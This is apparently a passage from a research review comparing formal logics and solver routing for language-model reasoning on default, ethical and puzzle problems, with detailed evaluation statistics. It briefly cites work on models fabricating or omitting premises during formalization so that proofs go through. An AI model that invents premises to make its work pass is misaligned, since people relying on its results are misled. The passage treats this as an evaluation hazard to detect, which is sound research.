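- **ASPIC+**, which builds arguments and works out which ones defeat which, rejected both arguments in its cautious mode. In a more permissive mode it can return two alternatives, one for each verdict.

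The ASP result depends on how one writes the rules. If each rule applied only when the program could not derive the other rule's conclusion, the program would have two answer sets, as with the two diagnoses for chest pain.

Once the second rule takes priority, Defeasible Logic and ASPIC+ both yield the conclusion that Mary is not liable. The standard input language of ASP has no priorities between rules, but writing the exception into a rule gives the same result. Calegari and colleagues therefore emphasize how much the systems converge.

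They then let Mark contradict Edward about the guidelines as well. In Defeasible Logic, the two claims cancel out. Nothing now establishes that Mary followed the guidelines, so the second rule no longer applies and Mary is liable. In ASPIC+, an unresolved argument can still block others. Mary is liable if we accept Mark's claim but not if we accept Edward's, so her liability does not hold in every alternative. The answer to a question about this case would be "liable" under Defeasible Logic and "undecided" under ASPIC+.

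The legal rule requires the first result, which Calegari and colleagues call surprising. A doctor who causes harm is liable *unless it is proven* that the doctor was careful, and two experts who contradict each other do not prove this. If the patient had to prove negligence instead, the same tie should clear Mary. The burden of proof determines the right label here, and a logic gives that label only if it happens to treat ties as the burden of proof requires.

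*Know Your Exceptions*, by Sacco, Bozzato and Kutz, argues that it is hard to choose a default formalism for a particular domain because the formalisms rest on different assumptions about what an exception is. It also distinguishes three reasons why a case might not fit a general statement. If a school is said to be reachable only by bus or train but Bob arrives by car, the statement is false. If every student is supposed to have a unique card number but Alice's record shows a duplicate, the record is wrong. If students have no salary but Eve is a doctoral student with a bursary, the general statement and the facts about Eve can both stand, and Eve is an exception. All three have the form of a rule followed by a case that breaks it, so whoever labels such a problem must first decide which kind of case it is.

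### Students and the experts' benchmark answers

AI researchers recognized this problem in the 1980s. Their formalisms differed on which default inferences were correct, so in 1989 Vladimir Lifschitz published 25 benchmark problems with the answers that researchers in the field generally accepted. In *Human Benchmarks on AI's Benchmark Problems*, Elio and Pelletier (1993) checked whether people outside the field gave the same answers.

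The simplest problem asks where heavy block B is, given that heavy blocks are normally on the table but heavy block A is not. The benchmark answer is "on the table", because an exception for one block doesn't affect the other. Elio and Pelletier turned four such problems into stories about things like electric drills and confidential bids, and gave them to 80 psychology students. The students gave the benchmark answer 58.5% of the time. In 17.6% of cases they said they couldn't tell, and in 10% they expected the second object to behave like the exception.

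The share of benchmark answers ranged from 45% to 76%, depending on the version. It was lowest when the story specified where the exceptional object was and listed features that the two objects shared. A second study, *On Reasoning with Default Rules and Exceptions* (Elio and Pelletier, 1996), examined this effect more closely with 69 students. In one story, medical journals are usually in the health sciences library, but *Cardiac News* is in a departmental reading room, and students had to say where *Drug Developments* was. When the stories mentioned no shared features, students applied the default 70% of the time. This fell to 54% when the shared features were superficial, such as light-blue covers, and to 45% when the shared features could explain the exception, such as both journals being expensive, prone to theft and used daily by medical students.

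The students who departed from the default in the last version were arguably reasoning well. If theft explains why one journal is kept elsewhere, it is also a reason to expect the other to be. Their question also included more detail than Lifschitz's, so their answers do not refute his. But 30% of the answers departed from the benchmark even without shared features. Kirkpatrick and Sterken's eight patterns include three of the same four problems, and their models averaged between 59% and 62% on them, close to the students' 58.5%. The models answered yes or no while the students wrote their own answers, so the match may be a coincidence. Under an expert key, though, a model that answered as many of these students did would be marked wrong.

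Ford (2005), in *Human nonmonotonic reasoning*, also found that people have difficulty with default problems, but not all their unexpected answers were mistakes. On some problems where the expected answer was "can't tell", people reached rational conclusions by noticing that one argument was logically stronger than another.

Elio and Pelletier also asked half of the students in the 1993 study what a *robot* should conclude. On two of the four problems, these students answered differently from the others, mostly by choosing "can't tell" more often. They apparently wanted a machine to be more cautious than they were. If that attitude is common, we could not learn even from a survey of human reasoning which answers people want from an AI system.

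### What an expert key can settle

Students also make mistakes in ordinary deduction, and nobody revises logic textbooks to fit those mistakes. Experts could write the answer key for default and ethical problems too.

An answer key for deduction can rest on an independent standard: an inference is valid if the conclusion is true whenever the premises are. Pelletier and Elio (1997), in *What should default reasoning be, by default?*, argue that default reasoning lacks such a standard. AI researchers justify their work on it by pointing to how good people are at it, but rely on their own intuitions about which conclusions are correct. If human skill is the reason for building such systems, evidence about what people conclude is relevant.

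This objection is much weaker when a problem states its own rules. BoardgameQA specifies which rule takes priority, and the malpractice rule specifies who has to prove what. An expert who applies such rules correctly has the right answer, no matter how many students would disagree. The same is true of a test that explicitly asks for strict deduction. Much of law, tax and company policy also states its rules, although the disagreements over ContractNLI show that real documents leave a good deal unstated.

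An answer key can be correct for the stated rules and still favour one formalism. Xiu and Liu took both their problems and their labels from ASP. ASP's 57-point lead over SMT on their sceptical questions therefore shows that ASP suits defaults as ASP defines them, but not necessarily default reasoning as people practise it. ASP's 22-point lead on BoardgameQA is better evidence that it suits people's default reasoning, because the English text of those problems specifies which rule takes precedence.

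Everyday and moral inferences seldom come with such instructions. The experts know that Ross's inference is valid in KD, and many of them consider this a fault in KD. Their expertise lets them say what follows in each logic, but not which logic a speaker had in mind. Giving each problem two labels, as Ozeki and colleagues did in 2026, at least makes the choice of logic explicit. With a single label, a low score for KD could mean that the system reasoned badly or that it reasoned correctly in a logic that was rejected for the answer key. BENR's ethics cases avoid this problem only because the system should prove every hypothesis, so a logic is not penalized for also proving that you must tell the truth or lie.

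## Whether a system can choose the logic for each problem

Ishay and Lee found that ASP beat SMT on defaults but lost to it on most puzzles, so a system that could tell the two kinds of problem apart should do better than either logic alone. This suggests another test of whether logics suit particular domains. If they do, and a model can recognise from the English which logic a problem needs, choosing a logic for each problem should beat using the best single logic for all of them.

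### The best fixed logic, the chooser and the perfect chooser

To judge such a system, we need three scores: the accuracy of the best fixed logic, the accuracy of the chooser, and the accuracy of a perfect chooser, which picks a logic that succeeds whenever there is one. Take an invented test with 100 problems and two logics:

| Solved by | Problems |
|---|---|
| Both A and B | 50 |
| Only A | 20 |
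| Only B | 10 |
| Neither | 20 |

A is the best fixed logic and solves 70 problems, while a perfect chooser would solve 80. The choice matters on only 30 problems. Tossing a coin would get about 15 of them right, for a total of about 65. A chooser that is right on 18 of the 30 solves 68, which is better than the coin but worse than always using A. It has to be right on more than 20 to beat A. At 24 it solves 74, which gains four of the ten extra problems available.

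Choosing a logic at random is a weak baseline because its expected score is the average of the logics' scores, which cannot exceed the score of the best single logic.

### Why a perfect chooser looks too good

A model may translate the same problem correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Suppose logics A and B each have a 70% chance of solving every problem, independently of each other. Choosing between them doesn't help, because the system can expect to score 70% either way. But if researchers run each logic once and count a problem as solved by a perfect chooser whenever at least one run succeeds, the chooser's expected score is 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 91%. The extra 21 points come from having two attempts and knowing afterwards which one worked.

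Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, separates the two quantities for systems that choose among language models. If the options solve a problem with probabilities p₁, …, p_M, then

R = max(p₁, …, p_M)

U = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_M).

R is the best any system can do if it must choose one option before seeing the results. U is the chance that at least one option succeeds, if the runs are independent. With ten options that each succeed 10% of the time, R is 10% and U is 65%.

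The problem is older than language models. Cameron, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Bias in Algorithm Portfolio Performance Evaluation*, studied programs that search for solutions to Boolean formulas. Many of these programs make random choices, so the researchers ran each randomised program 50 times on every problem and defined the perfect chooser as one that picks the program with the best average. On one set of problems, using averages removed about 15% of the apparent gap in running time between the best single program and a perfect chooser.

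Averaging over a few runs doesn't remove the bias completely, because the highest of several noisy averages is often high partly by chance. *The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found that the bias still inflated accuracy by up to 8.7% with ten runs per model. But the bias can be small compared with the real differences. In *The Routing Plateau* (2026), the perfect chooser scored 82.7% on single runs, 14 points above the best actual chooser, and its score stayed close to that with a majority vote over ten runs.

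*HYBRIDMIND* (2024) was an early system that chose between reasoning in English and in a symbolic language. At least one of the two methods gave the right answer about 17% more often than English alone did. Here too, some of the gain may come just from having a second attempt.

### Choosing among three formalisms

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Selection of Symbolic Languages for Improving LLM Logical Reasoning*, had GPT-4 choose among first-order logic, logic programming and Boolean satisfiability (SAT), which describes a problem with true-or-false variables and constraints on them. The prompt lists each language's best uses, features, typical problems and example phrases, such as "X is to the left of Y" for SAT. GPT-4 picks a language and translates the problem into it, then Prover9, Pyke or Z3 solves it.

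The table gives accuracy on three datasets and on a mixed set with 100 problems from each.

| Method | ProntoQA | ProofWriter | LogicalDeduction | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic programming | 93.6% | 78.8% | 36.3% | 69.3% |
| FOL | 98.8% | 95.5% | 42.0% | 79.7% |
| SAT | 80.6% | 63.8% | 90.0% | 78.7% |
| Random choice | 88.8% | 77.5% | 53.3% | 70.7% |
| Chooser | 99.8% | 96.0% | 91.3% | 96.0% |

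On the mixed set, the chooser beat FOL, the best fixed language, by 16 points. The abstract gives this gain as 25%, which is closer to the 25-point gain over random choice. A perfect chooser could have added at most another four points.

This is a large gain, but a much simpler rule would have achieved nearly all of it. Using FOL for ProntoQA and ProofWriter and SAT for LogicalDeduction gives an average of 94.8% over the three datasets, so the chooser only needed to recognise the ordering puzzles. Within each dataset, it beat the best fixed language by 1.3 points or less. If the datasets have their usual sizes of 500, 600 and 300 problems, that is three to five problems each, which could easily be luck.

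FOL did so badly on the ordering puzzles because GPT-4 seldom wrote translations that Prover9 could run, even though FOL can express the order of books on a shelf. Only 32% of the translations ran, but 89% of those gave the right answer. With SAT, 94% ran and 95% of those were right. With logic programming, Pyke ran 74% of the translations, but only 42% of those gave the right answer, which looks more like a poor fit between the language and the puzzles. A system that chooses the logic for each problem gains by avoiding both languages, so its success doesn't show whether a language was hard for GPT-4 to write or poorly suited to the puzzles.

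### Composing solvers

The system in *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition*, by Xu, Beckmann and colleagues, can handle several questions in one prompt. A model first splits the text into questions and labels each with a type. A router then assigns each question to a solver: Pyke for logic programming, Prover9 for FOL, MiniZinc for constraint puzzles or Z3 for SMT. The test combined 2,304 problems from five datasets, including one that asks whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial.

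With GPT-4o, the system solved 92.1% of the problems, compared with 29.0% when it assigned solvers at random. Xu and colleagues did not report how well any single solver would have done on the whole test, so we can't tell how much choosing a solver for each problem improved on using the best one throughout. The random version also worked from the original text instead of the prepared questions, so the choice of solver was not the only difference between the two versions.

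The models were much better at choosing a solver than at translating problems for it. The router picked the expected solver 98.0% of the time with GPT-4o and 99.3% with DeepSeek-V3.1, but DeepSeek solved only 73.4% of the problems. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model, picked the expected solver 97.7% of the time but solved only 12.6% of the problems. Training it on about 5,000 translations raised the share it solved to 50.1% with the same routing.

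Choosing the right logic also doesn't guarantee that a solver helps. On FOLIO, GPT-4o scored 69.1% with Prover9 and 76.0% when it answered directly with the router's output as a hint.

### When researchers disagree about the right solver

The "expected solver" in these figures is the one the researchers assigned to the whole dataset in advance. Fan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SymbolLKG*, also built a router, which chooses among Z3, Prover9 and Pyke, and reported that it was right 86% of the time. But they treated Prover9 as the right choice for ProofWriter, whereas Xu and colleagues chose logic programming. The SymbolLKG router sent 92% of its ProofWriter problems to Prover9, and all of those choices would be wrong by Xu and colleagues' standard.

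Experimental results are also mixed. Prover9 beat Pyke by 17 points on ProofWriter in the adaptive selection study, but Xu and colleagues' system reached 94.7% on the same dataset with Pyke. Choosing a solver other than the expected one may not reduce accuracy. The SymbolLKG router picked the expected solver for only 53% of ProntoQA problems, but the full system scored 100%. Fan and colleagues explain that either Pyke or Prover9 can handle the dataset's chains of rules.

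A router can also reach a high score by recognising a dataset's style. Xu and colleagues used a different template for each kind of dataset, and their instructions for labelling SMT problems require a "trial description", which fits the clinical-trial dataset but few other constraint problems. Their results on ordering puzzles also support this. The system mislabelled puzzles with three objects more often than puzzles with seven, although both need the same kind of logic. The researchers suggest that the model had fewer clues in the shorter text.

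In SymbolLKG, the router often relied on the list of possible answers. Fan and colleagues report that the words "true, false, or unknown" reliably led it to choose Prover9. These words carry some logical information, because they show that a statement is not false just because it cannot be proved. But default problems such as those in MultiLogicNMR offer the same three answers. A router that relied on the answer list would send these problems to a monotonic prover, which would probably answer "unknown" far too often, as SMT did.

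Systems that choose among language models have similar weaknesses. In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025), adding mathematical or coding keywords to unrelated questions changed the choice of model 98% of the time on average. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial routers. Most sent nearly all the questions from a given source to one model, and none beat a random choice between two well-chosen models at the same cost. Choosing among logics may offer more benefit than choosing among models, since a strong model tends to be better at everything, but a router for logics could take the same shortcuts.

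### Routing by level of reasoning

Instead of choosing a solver, a system can choose how much logic to write. Oh, Stern and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory*, used a system of this kind as a baseline for their own method. A model sorts each task into one of three levels, all of which use Z3:

- **Simple decisions.** The model decides the answer itself and writes a program with a single true-or-false variable, so Z3 has almost nothing to do.
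- **Propositional logic.** The model breaks the task into conditions, judges each one, and joins them with "and", "or" and "not".
- **First-order logic.** The model also uses quantifiers, arithmetic or relations between things.

On nine of the ten tasks, the router scored lower than a model that answered directly after seeing a few examples. The router averaged 29% on the five legal tasks, compared with 61% for the other model, and 51% on the five general language tasks, compared with 68%. On one legal task it was right only 2% of the time, which is so far below guessing that broken programs seem a more likely cause than bad choices of level. We can't tell how much each contributed without scores for each level used on its own.

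In Logitext, the researchers' method, a person marks up a document to show which parts are logical and which need judgment, so the system doesn't choose a level itself. For example, a policy might ban posts that are hateful *and* an immediate threat. The language model judges whether a post is hateful and whether it is an immediate threat, and Z3 applies the "and". Logitext beat direct answering on four of the five legal tasks, but on the fifth it scored 33%, against 72% for direct answering. Oh and colleagues attribute such failures mainly to wrong judgments about individual clauses.

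### Choosers without obligations or defaults

None of these systems can choose a deontic logic or ASP, and nobody seems to have published one that can. Farjami and colleagues fixed the logic in advance for each run, though their results suggest that such a choice could matter. The systems that do choose a logic show that a model can tell ordering puzzles from chains of rules, which is probably easier than noticing that "birds fly" allows exceptions.

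Ishay and Lee's averages suggest roughly how much a system could gain by choosing its logic. Picking the better of ASP and SMT for each of their seven test sets would give 76.7%, compared with 72.1% for ASP alone. But ASP with the compact guide reached 78.0% on the same sets, so adding the guide helped slightly more than choosing between the two formalisms would have. A system that chooses its logic could also use the guide.

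*Do Large Language Models Excel in Complex Logical Reasoning with Formal Language?* (2025) suggests avoiding the choice of logic by solving each problem in several formats and taking a majority vote. This should help when the formats lead to unrelated mistakes, but on default problems FOL and SMT are likely to produce the same one. If both return "unknown", they outvote ASP even when ASP is right.

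### Problems that need two logics

Some problems have no single right logic. Suppose you ought to release a rescued bird if it can fly, and keep it if it cannot. Tweety is a rescued bird, and birds normally fly, so you ought to release Tweety. If Tweety turns out to be a penguin, you ought to keep it. A router may label this problem "ethical" and send it to KD, which cannot withdraw the conclusion that Tweety flies, or label it "default" and send it to ASP, where the model has to write its own rules for obligation.

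One solution is to use ASP to work out whether Tweety flies, then pass the answer to KD, which derives the duty. When the information about penguins arrives, the system runs ASP again and replaces the fact it gave to KD. Xu and colleagues' design allows one solver to pass its output to another, but their tests did not require this. The tests joined three unrelated problems in each prompt and counted the prompt as solved only if all three answers were right. The system solved 54.4% of the prompts. If it had solved each problem separately with its usual 92.1% accuracy, we would expect about 78%, so having to separate even unrelated questions lowered accuracy.

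Passing results between logics is also harder when defaults conflict. In Xiu and Liu's example, John's symptoms lead to two answer sets, one with acid reflux and one with a heart attack. Suppose either diagnosis would oblige the doctor to arrange a follow-up appointment. If ASP passes on only what holds in every answer set, KD receives neither diagnosis and cannot derive the duty. The system has to run KD on each answer set and check whether the duty follows every time.

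Facts can depend on duties too. If a colleague promised to feed the birds, we normally expect that they have, so we ought not to feed them again. The reasoning goes from a duty to a fact and then to another duty, so the system has to switch logics twice.

The case of the feverish patient is even harder to divide between ASP and KD, because the exception is part of the ethical reasoning. The fever cancels the patient's refusal as a reason against treatment. If ASP handled the facts and KD the duties, KD would have no way to withdraw that reason. ASP would first have to determine which reasons count, so it would do most of the ethical reasoning.

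## What an evaluation needs to show which logic suits which domain

KD's lead over FOL on ethical problems could come from its operators for duty or from its short formulas, and ASP's lead over SMT on MultiLogicNMR partly reflects an answer key that came from ASP. Reanalyzing the published scores can't separate these explanations, so a new experiment would have to rule them out one by one. FOL, KD and ASP would be good formalisms to compare because, of the three, only KD has obligation built in and only ASP can withdraw a conclusion.

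### How the gap changes between domains

Let s(A, 1) be the share of problems in domain 1 that a model solves with logic A. The quantity to estimate is

Δ = [s(A, 1) − s(B, 1)] − [s(A, 2) − s(B, 2)].

Each bracket is A's lead over B in one domain, and Δ is the change in that lead between domains. With GPT-4o, KD led FOL by 64 points on BENR's ethics folder and trailed it by 30 on commonsense, so Δ was 94 points. The commonsense figure comes from only ten problems.

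If a formalism did well only because it had a stronger solver or a more familiar notation, its lead would rise by a similar amount in both domains, so most of the effect would cancel out of Δ. A large Δ is not enough to show a reversal, because the two leads must also have opposite signs.

Researchers also have to decide which problems their conclusion covers. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes benchmark accuracy (accuracy on the questions in a test) from generalized accuracy (accuracy on the wider population of similar questions). Someone choosing a logic for medical ethics needs to know its generalized accuracy. Estimates of generalized accuracy have wider error bars because the choice of questions adds uncertainty, so two systems can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

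### Sorting problems without mentioning a logic

If "ethical" meant "needs an operator for obligation", KD would suit ethical problems by definition. To avoid this circularity, researchers can sort the problems before any system attempts them, using features that a reader with no training in logic could check. Two yes-or-no questions are enough for the three formalisms here. Does a hypothesis state what someone must, may or must not do? Do the premises contain a general statement and an exception to it? Together they give four domains:

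| | No exception | An exception |
|---|---|---|
| No duty | Commonsense (the park bench) | Default (Tweety the penguin) |
| A duty | Duties (a promise to help a neighbour) | Duties with exceptions (the feverish patient) |

BENR's ethics folder mixes the two domains in the bottom row. KD might do well on one and badly on the other, and a single ethics score would hide that. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise advises evaluators to measure the components of a skill separately. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

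Two people should independently sort the problems into domains, and the researchers should publish how often they agreed. Problems in different domains should also have similar numbers of premises and inference steps. If the default problems were much longer, for example, their length might explain a change in the gap between logics.

### Every problem in every logic with several models

Every model should attempt every problem in every formalism, so that no logic scores higher just because its problems were easier. Using several current models from different developers also makes it less likely that the result reflects one model's training.

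The pattern may still vary between models. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyses 29,923 results from 54 models on nine benchmarks, with each model running in one of 13 scaffolds, the software that lets a model act as an agent. The analysis has separate terms for how well a model suits a benchmark and how well a model and scaffold work together on it. Either can change the ranking of models even when their average performance stays the same. A formalism acts much like a scaffold, so testing only one model would not show whether ASP suits defaults or that model happens to write defaults well in ASP.

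Testing several models doesn't completely remove the problem of familiarity. If all of them were trained on far more FOL than ASP, they may share a weakness in ASP.

### The same vocabulary, guidance and number of repairs

BENR's FOL formulas were much more detailed than its KD formulas. Researchers can remove this difference by supplying a vocabulary for each problem, such as Treats(x, y) for "x treats y", and requiring every formalism to use it. Basic KD has no "all" or "some", but researchers can add them because LogiKEy defines KD inside HOL, which has both. Models normally choose their own vocabulary, so a smaller run without the supplied one would show how much that choice matters.

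Each formalism also needs a guide of about the same length. Ishay and Lee's compact guide raised ASP's average on puzzles and plans by about 12 points, which is larger than many of the gaps between logics. FOL's guide should include ready-made axioms about duty, so that KD doesn't have an advantage from its built-in principles.

Even with the same number of repair rounds, repair can help some formalisms more than others because some solvers give more helpful messages. Isabelle can point to the step that failed, whereas clingo may report only that a program has no answer set. Publishing first-draft scores alongside the final scores would show how much of a gap between formalisms comes from repair.

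Prompts are harder to match. The International Network's guide says that the scoring of outputs should always stay the same, but that a prompt unsuited to a model reveals little about what the model can do. Likewise, a prompt developed for FOL may work badly for ASP and reveal little about how well ASP suits the domain. A fair compromise is to allow each formalism the same number of prompt revisions and to make them on problems that don't count towards the results. The guide calls using the same data for revisions and results "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in this kind of work.

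To keep the two sets apart, an evaluation should put all versions of a problem in the same set. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used a mathematics test that contains easier and harder versions of the same original questions. When Qiu first divided the templates within each difficulty level, nearly all the original questions in the smaller set also appeared in the larger one at another level.

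### Penalizing proofs of too much

BENR's consistency check rejects contradictory premises, but a consistent translation that makes too much provable can still get full marks. To prevent this, an evaluation can pair each set of premises with two hypotheses. For the feverish patient, these could be that you ought to give the treatment and that you ought not to. The model receives both, without any indication of which follows, and translates the premises once. The solver then tries to prove each hypothesis, and the problem counts as solved only if both verdicts are right.

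A system that proves everything or proves nothing will fail this problem. DDL_CJ solved the feverish patient problem under BENR's rule, but it might fail this one, because the new duty to treat does not cancel the old duty not to. In some other problems, both hypotheses should follow, or neither, so that the model can't assume exactly one is right.

Canoğlu and Qara (2026), in *Prove What You Can*, show that a test can miss a method's errors if every hypothesis follows from the premises. In their system, the model writes a proof in steps and gives an answer, and a prover checks each step. If the model's answer is "uncertain", the prover tries to settle the question using the steps that passed. Across four benchmarks and five models, this corrected 326 answers and made 19 correct answers wrong. It could introduce an error only where "uncertain" was correct, so a test without such problems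 would have recorded the corrections but not the errors.

Similarly, the model should be free to repair its formulas but not to add facts, unless researchers record every added premise and have someone check it against the text. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) adds fabrication, omission and contradiction to earlier lists of errors, which covered the translation of single sentences. These three errors can arise when a model translates several statements together. Fabrication is the most worrying here, because a proof can rest entirely on one invented premise.

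### Expert translations beside the models' own

All these controls still leave two explanations for a failure: the logic may not suit the problem, or the model may have translated it badly. A reference formalization, an expert's correct translation of the same problem, can separate them. The solver runs on both translations, which gives four scores for any two logics. Here are some invented ones, in per cent:

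| Domain | ASP, expert | FOL, expert | ASP, model | FOL, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 95 | 45 | 80 | 40 |
| Duties | 90 | 90 | 75 | 55 |

The four scores allow four comparisons:

- **Expert ASP with expert FOL** shows how well the logics fit the domain. ASP leads by 50 points on defaults and by nothing on duties.
- **Expert ASP with model ASP** shows what translation costs in ASP, which is 15 points in both domains.
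- **Expert FOL with model FOL** shows the same for FOL. The cost is 5 points on defaults and 35 on duties.
- **Model ASP with model FOL** shows what a user would see. ASP leads by 40 points on defaults and 20 on duties.

ASP's lead over FOL with the model's translations equals its lead with the expert's translations, minus the extra loss from translating into ASP rather than FOL. That gives 50 − (15 − 5) = 40 on defaults and 0 − (15 − 35) = 20 on duties. ASP leads on defaults because of the logic itself, and on duties because the model writes FOL badly. Better FOL training could therefore remove the lead on duties but not the lead on defaults.

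The experts need limits on how they translate, because a clever one can make almost any logic work. SMT can handle the Sinclair problem if someone closes the rules by hand, so an expert who did this would make SMT look as suitable for defaults as ASP. It would help to have two reference translations. In the strict one, the expert translates sentence by sentence, using only the formalism's own operators and the axioms in its guide. In the free one, the expert can write anything that preserves the meaning. The difference between the two scores shows how much the logic depends on workarounds.

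*From Hypothesis to Premises* (2025) tests translation without an expert. It takes a system in which a language model both translates and reasons, keeps the translations, and has a solver do the reasoning instead. The solver's answers then serve as a measure of translation accuracy. This works only where the logic fits the problem. If a model correctly wrote "birds normally fly" in a logic that could not use the default, the solver's wrong answer would look like a translation error.

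References can also be wrong. Brunello and colleagues found that Z3, run on FOLIO's original formulas, disagreed with the published label 18% of the time. Reviewers should judge whether each formula matches the English before they see the solver's result. If they instead corrected formulas until the solver agreed with the label, they could erase the effect this study is meant to measure, because a correct formula may give the wrong answer when the logic doesn't suit the problem.

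Some sentences have more than one correct translation. Brunello and colleagues found this in 18% of the FOLIO problems and 51% of the MALLS sentences they checked. A model that chooses a different reading from the expert hasn't necessarily made a mistake. *FOL-Proof* (2026) uses a fixed program, with no language model, to work out the readings the grammar allows. A solver then checks whether the model's formula is equivalent to one of them. The results distinguish formulas that don't match from cases the program or solver could not settle. This method works only for FOL, so KD and ASP would need a similar tool or human reviewers.

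### Labels that don't come from one of the logics

Annotators who don't know which formalisms are in the study should decide which hypotheses follow. Researchers should also specify in the questions whether "follows" means strictly or normally, because the answer for Tweety depends on it. Where informed people still disagree, as they do over Ross's inference, researchers can keep both labels, as in Ozeki and colleagues' two-label benchmark, and calculate Δ under each set. If the sign or rough size of Δ changes, the result depends on which labels are used.

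### Testing the gap within each domain

McNemar's test can compare two logics within each domain, but only if the researchers publish results for individual problems. In *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the field cannot diagnose faults in its tests without such data.

In the power calculations in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, the exact version of the test was considerably less likely to detect a real difference than the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. For the earlier split of 8 to 1, mid-p lowers the p-value from 0.039 to 2 × (1 + 4.5)/512 = 0.021.

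Comparing three logics in pairs across four domains takes 12 tests, and some could look significant by chance. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and tested all six pairs at the 5% level. At least one pair appeared to differ in 19% of the simulations. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, reduced this to 4%. On real data from six models, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three did after.

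Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. It compares the smallest of the 12 p-values with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Researchers should list the tests it covers before they see any results. For example, *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applies a correction to its main tests, including one for an interaction, and treats separate analyses of individual benchmarks as exploratory.

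Each success rate also needs an interval. The usual formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found by simulation that these 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. If a system solves ten problems out of ten, the usual interval has zero width, as if the system were certain never to fail. The Wilson interval, which they recommend for single rates, runs from 72% to 100%. For the difference between two systems on a small set of shared questions, they recommend a Bayesian interval that accounts for the pairing.

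### A model for the whole experiment

Separate tests for each domain don't test Δ. If KD leads significantly on duties but not on commonsense, the two leads may still not differ significantly from each other. A logistic mixed model can test the change directly. Let p be the chance that model m solves problem i, from domain d, in logic l. Then

log(p / (1 − p)) = α_m + β_l + γ_d + θ_ld + u_i + v_il.

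Here α_m is the model's general ability, β_l is the logic's overall advantage, and γ_d is how easy the domain is. θ_ld is the extra advantage of a logic in a particular domain. If all the θ terms are zero, every domain ranks the logics in the same order, so comparing the fit with and without these terms tests whether a logic's advantage depends on the domain.

The last two terms are random effects. The method assumes that their values across problems follow a bell curve around zero and estimates its width, rather than estimating a separate, unrestricted value for each problem. The term u_i is how easy problem i is in any logic. Leaving it out wastes information. In Mandujano Reyes's data, the standard error of the difference between two systems was 0.0157 when the model included subject categories but not individual questions, and 0.0130 when it included both.

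v_il is how well one problem happens to suit one logic, and leaving it out would be a worse mistake. With four models and three runs each, every problem has 12 attempts in each logic. If a problem's wording happens to suit KD, it may help KD in all 12. A method without v_il would treat them as separate evidence and make the θ terms look far more certain than they are.

Adding a term for each combination of model, logic and domain would show whether the pattern differs between models. If ASP suits default reasoning only with some models, the more likely explanation is how well those models translate problems into ASP.

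An evaluation should also report its results in percentage points, because the logistic scale can create a Δ that percentages don't show. Suppose one logic beats another by 70% to 50% in one domain and by 95% to 75% in the other. The lead is 20 points in both domains, but on the logistic scale it is 0.85 in the first and 1.85 in the second. The choice of scale can't create a reversal, because the logic with the higher success rate is ahead on both scales.

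### Repeated runs and the number of problems

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example with problems of every level of difficulty, in which a second run reduces the variance of a score by a third and four runs halve it. No number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of problems. Miller also warns against lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls randomness, to get steadier scores, because this changes the system under test and can make the score less precise.

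Repeated runs show whether a logic is unreliable or just unsuited to certain problems. NIST describes two tasks on which models averaged about 83%. On one, which involved reading tables, each question tended to get the same result every time, but some questions were much harder than others. On the other, which asked whether arguments were valid, the questions were more similar in difficulty, but the results varied more from run to run.

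The number of problems depends on the gap g that the study should be able to detect and on q, the share of problems that only one of the two logics solves. Medical researchers face the same task when they compare two tests on the same patients. *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment* uses this formula:

n = [z₁√q + z₂√(q − g²)]² / g²

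For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap, known as 80% power, z₂ is 0.84. With a gap of 20 points and 40% of problems solved by only one logic,

n = [1.96 × 0.632 + 0.84 × 0.6]² / 0.04 ≈ 77.

Smaller gaps need many more problems:

| Gap | Problems that only one logic solves | Problems needed per domain |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 40% | 77 |
| 10 points | 30% | 234 |
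| 5 points | 15% | 469 |

Miller's more general formula gives 71 and 228 for the first two rows because it uses a slightly different approximation. On two benchmarks with about 200 problems each, Canoğlu and Qara's system beat Logic-LM with every model, by around five points on average. The last row helps to explain why only one of the ten comparisons for individual models was significant after Holm's correction.

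Correcting for many tests raises the number. Dividing the 5% threshold by 12 changes z₁ to about 2.87, and the 77 problems become 135.

Testing Δ can take fewer problems than confirming a reversal. Suppose A leads by 10 points in one domain and B leads by 10 in another, with q at 30% in both. Without any correction, detecting the 20-point change with 80% probability takes about 114 problems per domain. Confirming both leads with the same probability takes about 306.

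These figures assume independent problems. If a test contains m versions of each of several originals, its effective size is n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of problems and ρ is the correlation between results on versions of the same original. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for one small model on the mathematics test. By this formula, ten versions each of ten originals are equivalent to about 13 independent problems. In Qiu's data, the standard deviation of the score was 9.2 points with this design and 2.7 points with 100 different templates. The correlation may be lower for the *gap* between two logics, since a hard original can be hard in both, but a pilot study would need to check this.

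### What the results table should contain

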